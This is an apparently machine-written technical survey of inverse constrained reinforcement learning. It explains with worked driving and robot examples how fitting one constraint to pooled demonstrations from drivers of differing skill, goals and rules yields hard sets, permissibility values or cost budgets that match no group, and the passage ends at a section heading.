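# Learning constraints from demonstrations by people of mixed skill who follow different rules

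## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations

Constraint inference means using records of what people did to work out which limits they were following. Its most developed form is inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits that the policy must respect. In the inverse problem, the program has to infer unwritten limits from the trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions) of skilled people who respected them.

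Driving is the standard example because much of what good drivers respect isn't in any rulebook. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars based on traffic, weather, road rules and social norms. The right gap varies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a motorway merge in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where the gap can shrink when traffic is slow and dense but has to grow in bad weather at speed. Such constraints are hard to write as a formula, and it is much easier to record people who already follow them.

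### The constrained Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work uses one formal model, the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in driving, the car's position and speed and where the other cars are), a set of actions (accelerate, brake, steer), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward r(s, a) scores each action a in state s; for a simple journey it might be minus the time taken. A discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less.

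The constraint comes in through two further pieces. A cost function c(s, a) charges each state and action, say 1 for every second that the car spends too close to the one in front. A budget α caps the total. The best policy is then the one that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ α

where E is the average over everything that might happen when the policy drives.

With a budget above zero, this is a soft constraint. It applies on average, so a single trip may exceed the budget if other trips stay far enough below it. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every trajectory, while as a soft constraint it lets one trajectory use 5 units if another uses 1. The usual way to model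 a hard constraint is to make all costs non-negative and set the budget to zero. This forbids every state-action pair with a positive cost, however small the cost is. Hard constraints suit walls and collisions, but they fit less well where chance plays a large part, since few policies can reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

One more object turns up constantly in what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

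ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the values of ρ add up to 1 over a long horizon, so ρ can be read as a breakdown of the driver's discounted time. Expected cost is the average of c under ρ, divided by (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a driver who spends 2% of discounted time too close to the car in front has an expected cost of 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, which is within a budget of 3 but exceeds a budget of 1. Expected reward has the same form, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward and cost, and comparing averages within this model cannot distinguish them.

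### What a reward-seeker would have done

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) illustrate the basic inference with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal, and two bridges lead there. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it, and the expert, who knows this, takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained there for reward alone takes the lower bridge. A learner that compares the two routes can notice that the expert gave up reward for no reason present in the simulator, and conclude that something rules out the lower bridge, without needing to know about the lion.

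The argument only works if the learner knows the reward. Otherwise, the expert might have taken the detour just because they like the upper bridge. Gaurav and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing both. Like most of the field, they take the reward as given and learn only the constraint. The justification is that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things", and the first half is usually easy to write down. That seems reasonable for a car journey, but less so when the people in the dataset want different things from the journey.

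Folding a constraint into the reward as a penalty may explain the demonstrations but fail when the rewards change. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a short route that leads past a lion and a longer route that avoids it. Suppose the short route earns 10 and the long route 9, and experts always take the long one. A penalty of 1.25 on the short route explains their choice as well as a prohibition does. But where the long route earns only 8.5, the short route is worth 8.75 after the penalty, so an agent that learned the penalty takes it and meets the lion, while an agent that learned the prohibition still takes the long route.

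### The likelihood of a trajectory under a forbidden set

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bridge argument into a statistical estimate. They start from a nominal model, a deliberately permissive description of the task. For cars in general it might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road has a limit of 100 km/h and a particular engine manages 4 m/s², and the aim is to find restrictions of this kind by watching. For behaviour they borrow the maximum-entropy model, which treats a demonstrator as a noisy optimiser: better trajectories are exponentially more likely, and worse ones remain possible. Given a forbidden set C, the probability of a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

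P(τ | C) = exp(β R(τ)) · I(τ, C) / Z(C)

I(τ, C) is 1 if the trajectory stays out of C and 0 if it enters. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over all trajectories that stay out, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets the demonstrator's skill. At β = 0 every permitted trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. The probability of a dataset is the product of its trajectories' probabilities.

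Suppose the route over the lower bridge earns a reward of 2, the route over the upper bridge earns 1, and β = 1. With nothing forbidden, a demonstrator takes the upper route with probability e / (e² + e), or about 0.27, and the probability that ten demonstrators in a row all take it is about 2 in a million. If the lower bridge is forbidden, that probability becomes 1. The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are the same either way, so the whole increase comes from the smaller Z(C). Maximum likelihood therefore forbids the set that removes as much probability as possible from the unconstrained model without removing any demonstrated trajectory.

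The last condition is strict. If one of the ten had crossed the lower bridge, the product would contain a zero, which would rule out this set. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. They leave relaxing this requirement to future work, for data not labeled as successes or failures.

A second difficulty is that if any set is allowed, the likelihood is highest when C contains everything that nobody happened to do. To avoid this, the algorithm builds C greedily. At each step it adds the single state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability, and it stops once an addition no longer brings the predicted distribution of trajectories much closer to the observed one. After any number of steps, the greedy set removes at least about 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove. On a 9-by-9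 grid, the share of wrongly added constraints fell as demonstrations accumulated, but it was high with fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule. In another test, the algorithm used demonstrations from 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of a floor, with the reward already learned from walks across the empty floor. It found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three free squares.

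The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to actions with uncertain outcomes by using maximum causal entropy, a variant of maximum entropy.

### The permissibility function and its gradient

Testing candidate states one by one does not work when states are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no indicator with a neural network φ(s, a) that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how acceptable an action is in a state. Papers call this network a classifier or a feasibility function; this report uses the term "permissibility function". The permissibility of a trajectory, φ(τ), is the product over its steps, so one clearly unacceptable step brings it close to 0. The cost of a step is 1 − φ(s, a).

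With φ in place of the indicator, the average log-likelihood of N demonstrations τᵢ is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [β R(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)] − log ∫ exp(β R(τ)) φ(τ) dτ

To improve φ, differentiate with respect to the network's parameters. The reward term drops out, because it doesn't depend on them. The derivative of the last term is an average of ∇ log φ(τ) in which each trajectory has weight proportional to exp(β R(τ)) φ(τ). That weight is exactly the maximum-entropy probability of the trajectory under the current guess of the constraint. So

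∇L = (average of ∇ log φ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log φ over the nominal trajectories)

where the nominal trajectories come from a policy that pursues the known reward under the current φ. If φ were a plain table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, the derivative with respect to log φ(s, a) would be the average number of visits to that pair per demonstration, minus the average number per nominal trajectory.

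Most of the later sections depend on this difference in visits. If demonstrators spend 0.1 time steps per trip too close to the car in front and the nominal policy spends 4, the difference is −3.9, and φ falls for those states. In the middle of an empty lane, both might spend 200 steps, so φ does not change there. As φ falls, the nominal policy keeps a longer gap, and φ stops falling once the policy also spends only 0.1 steps too close. The demonstrators' figure is an average over everyone in the dataset, whoever they were, so pooling affects φ through this average.

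A flexible network will also overfit a limited dataset, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that rewards values of φ close to 1. Like the greedy stopping rule, this term favors forbidding only as much as is needed to explain the data.

### The alternating loop

The nominal trajectories depend on φ and are also needed to update it, so the algorithm has to alternate between generating trajectories and updating φ.

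1. Initialise the permissibility network and the policy at random.
2. Train the policy to maximise reward, plus a bonus for randomness, while its expected cost under the current φ stays within a small budget. An adjustable price on cost rises whenever the policy overspends. The budget can't be exactly zero, because the network never outputs exactly 1 and no policy would qualify.
3. Run the policy and collect nominal trajectories.
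4. Update φ with the gradient above, several times over. Retraining a policy is slow, so the algorithm reuses the same trajectories and reweights each step by the ratio of the new φ to the old.
5. Break off when φ has moved so far that the old trajectories no longer represent the policy it implies. Go back to step 2.

On a grid, for example, the policy in the first round goes straight to the goal. The experts didn't take that route, so the cells along it lose their permissibility. In the second round the policy takes the next-best shortcut, and those cells lose their permissibility too. This continues until the only good path left is the one the experts took.

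Anwar and colleagues tested the loop on two simulated robots, one with 113 state dimensions, in a world that forbade going more than 3 units backwards. Both their method and an adversarial imitation method they had adapted for comparison reached expert-level reward. The team then transferred the learned constraints to other robots, a simple point robot with a different reward and a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the constraint from their own method still allowed expert-level performance. The constraints from the adversarial method and a plain classifier forbade far too much, so agents under them committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored constraints altogether. An agent can have a low violation rate simply because it hardly does anything.

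For soft constraints, Gaurav and colleagues run a similar loop, but their update raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the experts' expected cost within a fixed budget. Fixing the budget doesn't limit which constraints can be represented, since doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. They prove that an idealised version converges to the expert's behaviour if the optimal policy is unique. The version they run lacks that guarantee because it uses a simpler optimisation, though it converged in their experiments.

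Two well-known drawbacks of the loop are that it solves a reinforcement learning problem in every round and that its half-trained policy may act dangerously if it explores outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to avoid both. They learn a local model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. This applies the bridge argument to trajectories that are only simulated in the learned model.

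### Why many constraints fit the same data

These methods do not identify a unique set of constraints. For example, if an expert's path from start to goal bends around the middle of a room, a block in the middle would explain the bend, but so would the same block plus a strip along the top or bottom wall, where nobody had any reason to walk. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses nearly the same example to show why the problem is ill-posed. Demonstrators may stay out of a place because it is forbidden or because they have no reason to go there, so their absence is evidence of a constraint only if the reward would otherwise draw them there.

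When several constraints explain the behaviour, the standard approach is to prefer the smallest. This is sensible, but it tends to miss rules that people had little reason to break. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, the true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, but the algorithm missed this rule because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. The omission is harmless until somebody reuses the inferred constraint with a new reward that makes the move attractive.

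Another common error is to infer constraints that don't exist. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, ran a greedy search on 20 trajectories in a 6-by-6 grid and identified the true obstacles, but also several ordinary tiles that nobody had visited. Some methods therefore infer a distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose how confident to be, for example 90%, that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the inferred constraint is very strict and the policy that obeys it earns little reward, so the user can see that more demonstrations are needed.

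### One demonstrator type, and three ways to break it

The likelihood, the gradient and the loop all depend on the assumption that every demonstration comes from one type of demonstrator, who acts close to optimally within a constraint. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still pose the problem with a dataset of optimal trajectories that obey the constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) likewise starts from safe demonstrations of a task with observable rewards and unknown constraints. Of the 18 entries in the survey's table of methods, 14 are for a single agent.

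A dataset that pools trajectories from many people can violate the assumption in three ways, each corresponding to one symbol in the likelihood.

People differ in skill, so no single β describes them all. A novice who drives slowly through a junction may look like someone obeying a low speed limit. If a novice accidentally clips the kerb, the trajectory breaks the constraint and suggests that hitting the kerb is allowed. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has an option to mix violating trajectories into the expert data, which can test how methods handle such mistakes.

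People also differ in their goals, so no single R describes them all. Shah and colleagues give the example of drivers who all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries, but some want the shortest route and others prefer a longer one with nicer scenery. A learner that assumes everyone is minimising time cannot tell the scenic detour from the detour around the lion. Having several tasks complicates inference even when the tasks are known. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) argues that it is not sufficient to simply pool the data and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards.

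People may also obey different constraints, in which case there is no single C to find. A lorry driver has a lower speed limit than a car driver on the same road, and both are driving correctly. Qiao, Liu and colleagues note in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* that real demonstrations often mix experts who follow different constraints, and that a single constraint function has trouble explaining them.

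Often there is no record of who produced each trajectory, and a single trajectory may not be enough to work it out. For example, a vehicle doing 70 on an open road where others do 100 could be driven by a nervous beginner, a sightseer, or a lorry driver at the legal limit for lorries.

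## What results when one constraint is fitted to everyone's data

The simplest way to handle a pooled dataset is to run one of the methods above on all the trajectories, as if a single type of demonstrator had produced them. The algorithms still return a constraint, but it often matches the rule of only one group, or of nobody. The details depend on whether the method learns a forbidden set, a permissibility function or a cost budget, but in all three cases the result follows from a short calculation about averages.

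The shares, visit rates and times in the worked cases are invented illustrations, not measurements.

### The pooled occupancy measure

Suppose that a dataset contains trips by several types of driver. Type k has mixture share w_k, and the shares add up to 1. Drawing a trip at random from the pool gives a trip by type k with probability w_k. At any time step t, therefore, the probability of finding the driver in state s taking action a is the sum of w_k P_k(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over the types. Multiplying by (1 − γ)γᵗ and adding up over time gives the occupancy measure of the pool:

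ρ_pool(s, a) = Σ_k w_k ρ_k(s, a)

The pooled occupancy measure is the share-weighted sum of the separate ones. The same holds for plain undiscounted counts of visits per trip. As the survey by Liu and colleagues points out, expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy. The weights therefore carry over unchanged to any cost function c, where J(c) is the expected total cost:

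J_pool(c) = Σ_k w_k J_k(c)

These equations weight people by their number of trips. An implementation that pooled the time steps from all trips and sampled from the pool would instead weight people by their time on the road. If lorries made 40% of the trips but each lorry trip took three times as long as a car trip, lorries would supply 67% of the time steps.

The pooled occupancy measure is also that of a single composite driver. Qiao and colleagues rely on a theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, where "valid" means that the visits to each state add up correctly given the starting points and the dynamics. If all types share starting points and dynamics, the weighted sum of their measures is valid too, so it belongs to one policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. In state s, this composite driver acts as type k would with probability proportional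 to w_k ρ_k(s), where ρ_k(s) is how often type k is in s.

In a city where taxis may use the bus lanes and private cars may not, the composite driver might behave like a taxi at one junction and enter the bus lane. It keeps behaving like a taxi there, because only taxis are ever in the lane, and at the next junction it may behave like a private car again. No real driver switches like this, but any method that uses only average visits, rewards and costs will produce the same result from the pooled data as from many trips by the composite driver.

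If the types have different dynamics, even this interpretation can fail. A loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a car, so there may be no policy for either vehicle that produces the average of their occupancy measures.

### Hard constraints: the least strict demonstrator decides

For a forbidden set, the size of the shares hardly matters. The method of Scobee and Sastry can only choose a set that every trip in the pool avoids, so a single crossing of the lower bridge would have ruled out forbidding it. They point out that if some demonstration breaks a constraint, the method may learn a less restrictive set.

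Suppose lorries may not exceed 80 km/h on some road and cars may not exceed 120. If the pool contains cars at every speed up to 120, nothing below 120 can stay forbidden. The learned rule is the rule for cars, and a lorry that follows it may do 120. In general, if type 1 has the true forbidden set C₁ and type 2 has C₂, and each type visits everything it is allowed to visit, the learned set can contain at most the overlap

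C₁ ∩ C₂

A single constraint fitted to everyone's data is, in each state, only as strict as the least strict demonstrator. If one group is the most careful about speed but the least careful about distance, the pooled constraint combines that group's distance rule with another group's speed rule. It can therefore be laxer than any single group's rule.

The extreme case is two groups with opposite rules. Qiao and colleagues simulated robots of two types, one forbidden to enter the region x ≤ −3 and the other forbidden to enter x ≥ 3. If each type's demonstrations cover the region forbidden to the other, a single constraint fitted to both cannot forbid any part of either region. A robot trained under that constraint could run in either direction. For one of these robots, the two-legged Half-Cheetah, Anwar and colleagues had earlier chosen the backward limit because running backwards is easier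 than running forwards. Without that limit, a robot trained to maximize reward has an incentive to run backwards into the region that half of the demonstrators never entered.

More data makes this problem worse. Suppose 1% of the trips come from drivers who always enter a state that everyone else must avoid. A pool of 300 trips contains at least one of theirs with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Collecting more trips mostly removes mistaken prohibitions when there is only one type of driver, but it also removes correct ones when there are several. A small dataset might preserve the majority's rule only because it happens to include nobody from the minority.

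The loss also depends on how the method divides up the candidate constraints. In Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, a candidate can be a feature that covers many states. If the only candidate about distance is "closer than 40 metres", one car at 35 metres eliminates it. If the candidates are bands 10 metres wide, the same car eliminates only the band from 30 to 40, and the shorter distances can remain forbidden. Narrow bands therefore lose less to an exception, but they are also more likely to be empty by chance, so the method needs more demonstrations before an empty band is good evidence of a constraint.

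The same logic helps when everybody obeys the same hard constraint. In the grid experiment by Shah and colleagues, only tiles that no demonstrator visited are candidates for prohibition. Someone who likes grass clears different tiles from someone who likes rocks. Pooling their walks can only shorten the list of candidates, and the true obstacles stay on it because neither person walks there. The hard-set likelihood does not include whether a visitor was subject to the rule, so it treats a visit that corrects a mistaken prohibition the same as one that erases a real rule.

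### Learned permissibility: a partial prohibition

A permissibility function can take values between allowed and forbidden, and fitting it to pooled data tends to produce these intermediate values. In the example of taxis and private cars, suppose one stretch of bus lane works as a shortcut. Taxis make 60% of the trips in the dataset and use the lane on 10% of their trips. Private cars make the other 40% and never use it. A driver who pursued the reward with no constraint would also use the lane on 10% of trips.

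The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The gradient for a cell, derived in the previous section, is the demonstrators' visits minus the nominal policy's visits. At the start, with full permissibility, the difference is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so φ falls and the nominal policy uses the lane less. Once it uses the lane on 6% of trips, the difference is zero and φ stops changing.

When the constraint is fitted to taxis alone, the difference is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 from the beginning, and φ stays at 1. When it is fitted to private cars alone, the difference remains negative as long as the nominal policy uses the lane at all, and φ moves towards 0. Fitting it to the pooled data gives a partial prohibition that neither group follows, since taxis use the lane more than 6% of the time and private cars never use it.

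The value of φ can be calculated too. In the maximum-entropy model, a trip through the lane has its weight multiplied by φ. If p is the rate with no constraint and q is the pooled rate, φ has to satisfy

pφ / (pφ + 1 − p) = q,  so  φ = q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.10 and q = 0.06, this gives φ ≈ 0.57, which is close to the taxis' share of the data. This happens in cells that few trips pass through because, as p gets small, φ approaches the mixture share of the group that behaves like an unconstrained driver. In this example, φ therefore mostly reflects the share of taxis in the dataset, rather than how risky the lane is or how unsure the method is about it. But φ is not a reliable measure of that share either, since it also depends on how often the lane is used. If taxis and unconstrained drivers both used the lane on 80% of trips, the same 60% share would give a φ of only 0.23.

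In the working algorithm, φ also depends on the cost budget and on a term added to reduce overfitting. Anwar and colleagues train the nominal policy under a small cost budget. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and a trip through the lane has a cost of 1 − φ. Once the budget binds, the policy can use the lane on at most 0.01 / (1 − φ) of its trips, which equals 0.06 when φ is about 0.83. Training still stops at a visit rate of 0.06, because the data determine that rate, but φ is quite different. The term against overfitting rewards values close to 1, so it moves φ a little further towards permission.

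Partial prohibitions cause more trouble when somebody reuses the constraint. In the maximum-entropy model, multiplying a trip's weight by 0.57 has the same effect as subtracting about 0.55 from its reward (with β = 1). The ban on private cars therefore acts as a penalty, with the weakness that the lion example showed for penalties in general. Suppose roadworks make the lane so attractive that an unconstrained driver would use it on 80% of trips. With φ at 0.57, the rate falls only to about 70%. A private car that follows this policy breaks its rule on most trips, and a taxi avoids the lane on some trips when it could legally use it.

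Rounding φ to 0 or 1 restores a clear rule, but the shares then decide whose rule it is. In the example with p = 0.10, a cut-off of 0.5 opens the lane to everyone if taxis supply more than about 53% of the trips and closes it to everyone if they supply less. (Pooled preferences have majority effects of their own.)

Another version of the problem treats constraint learning as a game in which one side chooses the cost function and the other chooses the policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this game to learn safe regions for control systems. The first side maximises the gap J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where π is the learner's policy and π_E the expert's. The second then maximises reward without exceeding the expert's cost under any candidate cost function. When demonstrations are pooled, J(π_E, c) is the weighted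 average described earlier. In the bus-lane example, the gap is initially 0.10 − 0.06, which is positive, so a cost function with values between 0 and 1 assigns the lane the maximum cost of 1. But the policy's cost may still equal the pooled expert's, so it can use the lane on up to 6% of trips. The resulting policy is the same as with fractional permissibility, though the compromise is now expressed as a quota.

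Pooling also changes what it means when the nominal policy and the demonstrations visit the same states. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that this overlap makes the two parts of the update pull in opposite directions, which slows training and can lead the method to classify safe states as unsafe. Gaurav and colleagues deal with it by estimating which state-action pairs are typical of the experts and giving little weight to nominal trajectories that resemble them. That is sensible with one type of expert, because overlap then means that the policy has started to behave well. In pooled data, a nominal trip through the bus lane may resemble a taxi trip and so get little weight, even though private cars avoid such trips. If taxi trips are common enough to count as typical, the remedy would favour the laxer rule.

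Qiao and colleagues found that methods with a single constraint had high violation rates for at least one type of robot in each of their simulated mixtures.

### Cost budgets: an average that fits nobody

Sometimes the cost function is known but the budget is not. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) gives the example of an electric vehicle whose sensors record battery level and temperature, though nobody has written down the safe ranges. The method takes the demonstrators' average cost as the budget. It imitates them without knowing the reward, while requiring the learner's expected cost to be no higher than theirs. During training, the penalty on cost rises when the learner is above the demonstrators' average and falls when it is below.

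Now take two types of driver on a motorway. Qiao and colleagues used a similar pair in a test built on recorded German motorway traffic: one type keeps at least 20 metres from the car in front and the other at least 40. Let the cost be 1 for every second spent closer than 40 metres, without discounting. Suppose the 20-metre drivers spend 30 seconds per trip in that range. The 40-metre drivers spend none. In a pool with 60% of trips from the 20-metre drivers and 40% from the 40-metre drivers, the budget comes out as

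0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 seconds

This budget is too tight for the 20-metre drivers, who would have to give up 12 seconds of driving that their own rule allows, and 18 seconds too lax for the 40-metre drivers. If 20-metre drivers made up 90% of the dataset and 40-metre drivers the other 10%, the budget would rise to 27 seconds, even though nobody's driving had changed.

A budget of 18 seconds also does not determine how a policy uses it. The policy could drive like a 20-metre driver on three trips out of five and like a 40-metre driver on the other two, or it could spend 18 seconds at close range on every trip. Because this cost function assigns the same cost to every distance below 40 metres, the policy could even spend those 18 seconds 5 metres behind another car, which both types of driver would refuse to do. The imitation part of Shao and colleagues' method would discourage this, but the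 budget alone does not. If someone reuses only the budget with a new reward, the 20-metre limit no longer applies.

Gaurav and colleagues instead fix the budget for the demonstrators' average cost and learn the cost function. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learned cost function penalises only close following. In the 60/40 pool, the average stays within 10 even if the 20-metre drivers incur a cost of 16.7, because the others incur none. The update pushes costs up, so it tends to use this slack. The learned constraint can therefore be one that 60% of the demonstrators violate in their ordinary driving, even though their trips helped to determine it. Gaurav and colleagues present the averaging as a way to tolerate noisy sensors and occasional violations in the data. It does this, but it cannot distinguish an occasional lapse from a group that follows another rule.

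Pooling can also make drivers look less skilled than they are, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that driving closer saves time, with diminishing returns: the best use of 18 seconds at close range saves 48 seconds per trip, and the best use of 30 seconds saves 60. Both types drive as well as their own rule permits. The average saving in the 60/40 pool is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36 seconds. An ideal driver limited to 18 seconds at close range would use them where they help most on every trip and save 48 seconds, so the composite driver looks 12 seconds worse than necessary.

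In general, a driver with the average budget can follow any mixture of two policies, so the best policy for that budget does at least as well as the mixture and often better. The basic argument in constraint inference is that lost reward is evidence that something is forbidden, so a method that also learns the cost function may wrongly add a prohibition to explain the missing 12 seconds. An analyst may instead wrongly conclude that the demonstrators lack skill.

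### How the answer changes with the mixture share

The table uses the same illustrative numbers and changes only the share of trips by the less strict type, which is taxis in the bus-lane example and 20-metre drivers in the budget example. The permissibility values use the maximum-entropy formula without the extra budget or the overfitting term.

| Share of the less strict type | Hard constraint on a state that this type enters | Permissibility of the bus lane | Budget for close following |
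|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | can stay forbidden | 0 | 0 seconds |
| 10% | lost after one visit | 0.09 | 3 seconds |
| 60% | lost after one visit | 0.57 | 18 seconds |
| 90% | lost after one visit | 0.89 | 27 seconds |
| 100% | lost after one visit | 1 | 30 seconds |

A fitted hard constraint changes abruptly when one trip by the less strict type enters the state, and further such trips don't change it. Permissibility functions and budgets change gradually with that type's share of the data. A few stray trajectories are therefore most harmful under a hard-constraint method, while an unrepresentative balance of drivers is a greater concern with permissibility functions and budgets.

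Each group's share of the data often has little to do with the rules anyone wants to learn. A camera over a motorway records more lorries at night, and a company that contributes its fleet data can change the shares in an afternoon. Retraining on the enlarged dataset then changes the constraint, and an engineer who compares the old and new versions might well mistake the difference for a change in driving habits.

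Small samples add variation to the budget even when the traffic stays the same. In the 60/40 example, each trip has a cost of either 30 or 0 seconds, and the standard deviation across trips is 14.7 seconds. The average of 20 randomly chosen trips has a standard error of 3.3 seconds, so two teams that each record 20 trips on the same road could easily get budgets of 15 and 21 seconds just because they recorded different numbers of each type of driver.

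### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is safe in one important sense if all types keep the same expected-cost budget under the same cost function. If J_k(c) ≤ α for every type k, then

J_pool(c) = Σ_k w_k J_k(c) ≤ Σ_k w_k α = α

for any shares whatever. Mixing policies that stay within a budget gives a mixture that stays within it, and the types can differ in their goals as much as they like. A hard constraint that everyone obeys is the special case with non-negative costs and a budget of zero, so pooling doesn't contradict a shared hard constraint either.

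The guarantee ensures only that the true constraint remains consistent with the data, so a method may still fail to recover it. Suppose everyone may spend up to 30 seconds per trip at close range, but hurried drivers use all 30 and sightseers use only 10. Given an equal mixture of the two, a method that adopts the demonstrators' average as its budget will report 20 seconds. This errs on the safe side, but it counts the hurried drivers' permitted trips as violations.

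Checking that a pooled dataset satisfies a proposed budget does not show that every group in it does. For example, an average of 18 seconds is within a budget of 20, even though the 20-metre drivers in that pool spend 30.

The argument also depends on the limit applying to an average. It can fail for a limit on the variance of speed. If one group drives at a constant 80 km/h and another at a constant 120 km/h, the variance within each group is zero, but an equal mixture of the two has a standard deviation of 20 km/h. The mixture would therefore break a strict variance limit that both groups keep. The standard constrained Markov decision process does not include such limits, but somebody may reasonably want to add one.

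Pooling can also be harmless when the rules differ, if the state contains the reason for the difference. If each record includes whether the vehicle is a taxi, "taxi in the bus lane" and "private car in the bus lane" are different states. One permissibility function can then give the first a value near 1 and the second a value near 0, without averaging them. This is probably the easiest solution where it is available, but often it isn't. Qiao and colleagues point out that vehicle datasets may have no labels for vehicle type, or labels that are coarse, incomplete or noisy.

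### Averaging constraints is not averaging actions

Imitation learning, which copies behaviour directly, has a better-known problem with mixed demonstrations. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that can represent only one way of driving may learn the average and drive straight into the obstacle. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, show this in a path-planning task with several efficient routes. A maximum-likelihood policy with a single mode averages over the routes and produces a poor path. Other training objectives make the policy settle on one good route, but then it has no alternative if something blocks that route.

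A more flexible policy, such as a mixture with a separate component for each route, avoids averaging actions. Freymuth and colleagues also recover a reward under which many routes score well. In their path-planning test, a 25-component policy trained on this reward found good routes that the 10-component policy used to learn the reward had missed. One reward function was enough because every route was good for anyone who wanted to take it.

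This kind of flexibility does not correct an averaged constraint. Suppose a mixture policy reproduces the motorway data perfectly, with 60% of its trips like those of 20-metre drivers and 40% like those of 40-metre drivers. It averages no actions, and a real person might have driven any of its trips. But its expected time at close range is still 18 seconds, and a budget fitted to that figure is still wrong for both groups.

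The obstacle example fails in the opposite way. Drivers who pass on the left and drivers who pass on the right both avoid the obstacle, so its pooled visit rate is zero and pooling preserves a hard constraint on it. The single-mode policy crashes because it averages the steering, even though the pooled data contain the correct constraint. Switching to a mixture policy fixes the averaging, but may therefore do nothing to correct errors in a constraint fitted to pooled data.

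Collecting more trips in the same proportions doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise. If 60% of trips have 30 seconds of close following and 40% have none, the average is 18 seconds, the same as if every trip had 18 seconds. Fitted budgets can't distinguish these two populations, but a histogram of seconds per trip would show two spikes for the first and one for the second.

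## Finding out how the demonstrators differ

A histogram of time spent at close range can reveal two groups of drivers, but not whether they differ in skill, in goals or in the rules they follow. Giving the slower group less weight makes sense if its members are novices, but if they are lorry drivers keeping to a lower limit, it discards most of the evidence for that limit. A few checks before choosing a method can help distinguish these cases, and the first is to look at what the dataset contains besides the trajectories.

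### Identity, task, equipment and conditions

The most useful label is who produced each trajectory, even if nobody has graded the people. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a large collection of chess games labelled with players' names but not their ratings. Its method uses such names to estimate skill. Names also help separate habits from accidents. The pooled rate of bus-lane entries can be the same whether one driver enters every day, probably because of permission or a bad habit, or a hundred drivers each enter once a year, probably by mistake.

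If the dataset records each demonstrator's task, such as a destination or instructions, the analyst can tell which reward to assume. The analyst can then compare sightseers with other sightseers instead of treating their detours as evidence that a road is forbidden.

Equipment and conditions affect what a demonstrator can do. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, survey methods that imitate recorded states without access to the actions. They classify datasets partly by whether the demonstrator has the same body and dynamics as the learner, and they warn that two robots of the same make can respond differently because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. Without this information, a method could wrongly infer a speed limit from a robot that moved slowly because its battery was low.

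The survey also distinguishes datasets whose experts vary in performance from datasets whose experts show distinct patterns of behaviour. This is close to the distinction needed here between differences in skill and differences in rules, but the trajectories aren't labelled with it.

### Six operators with known experience

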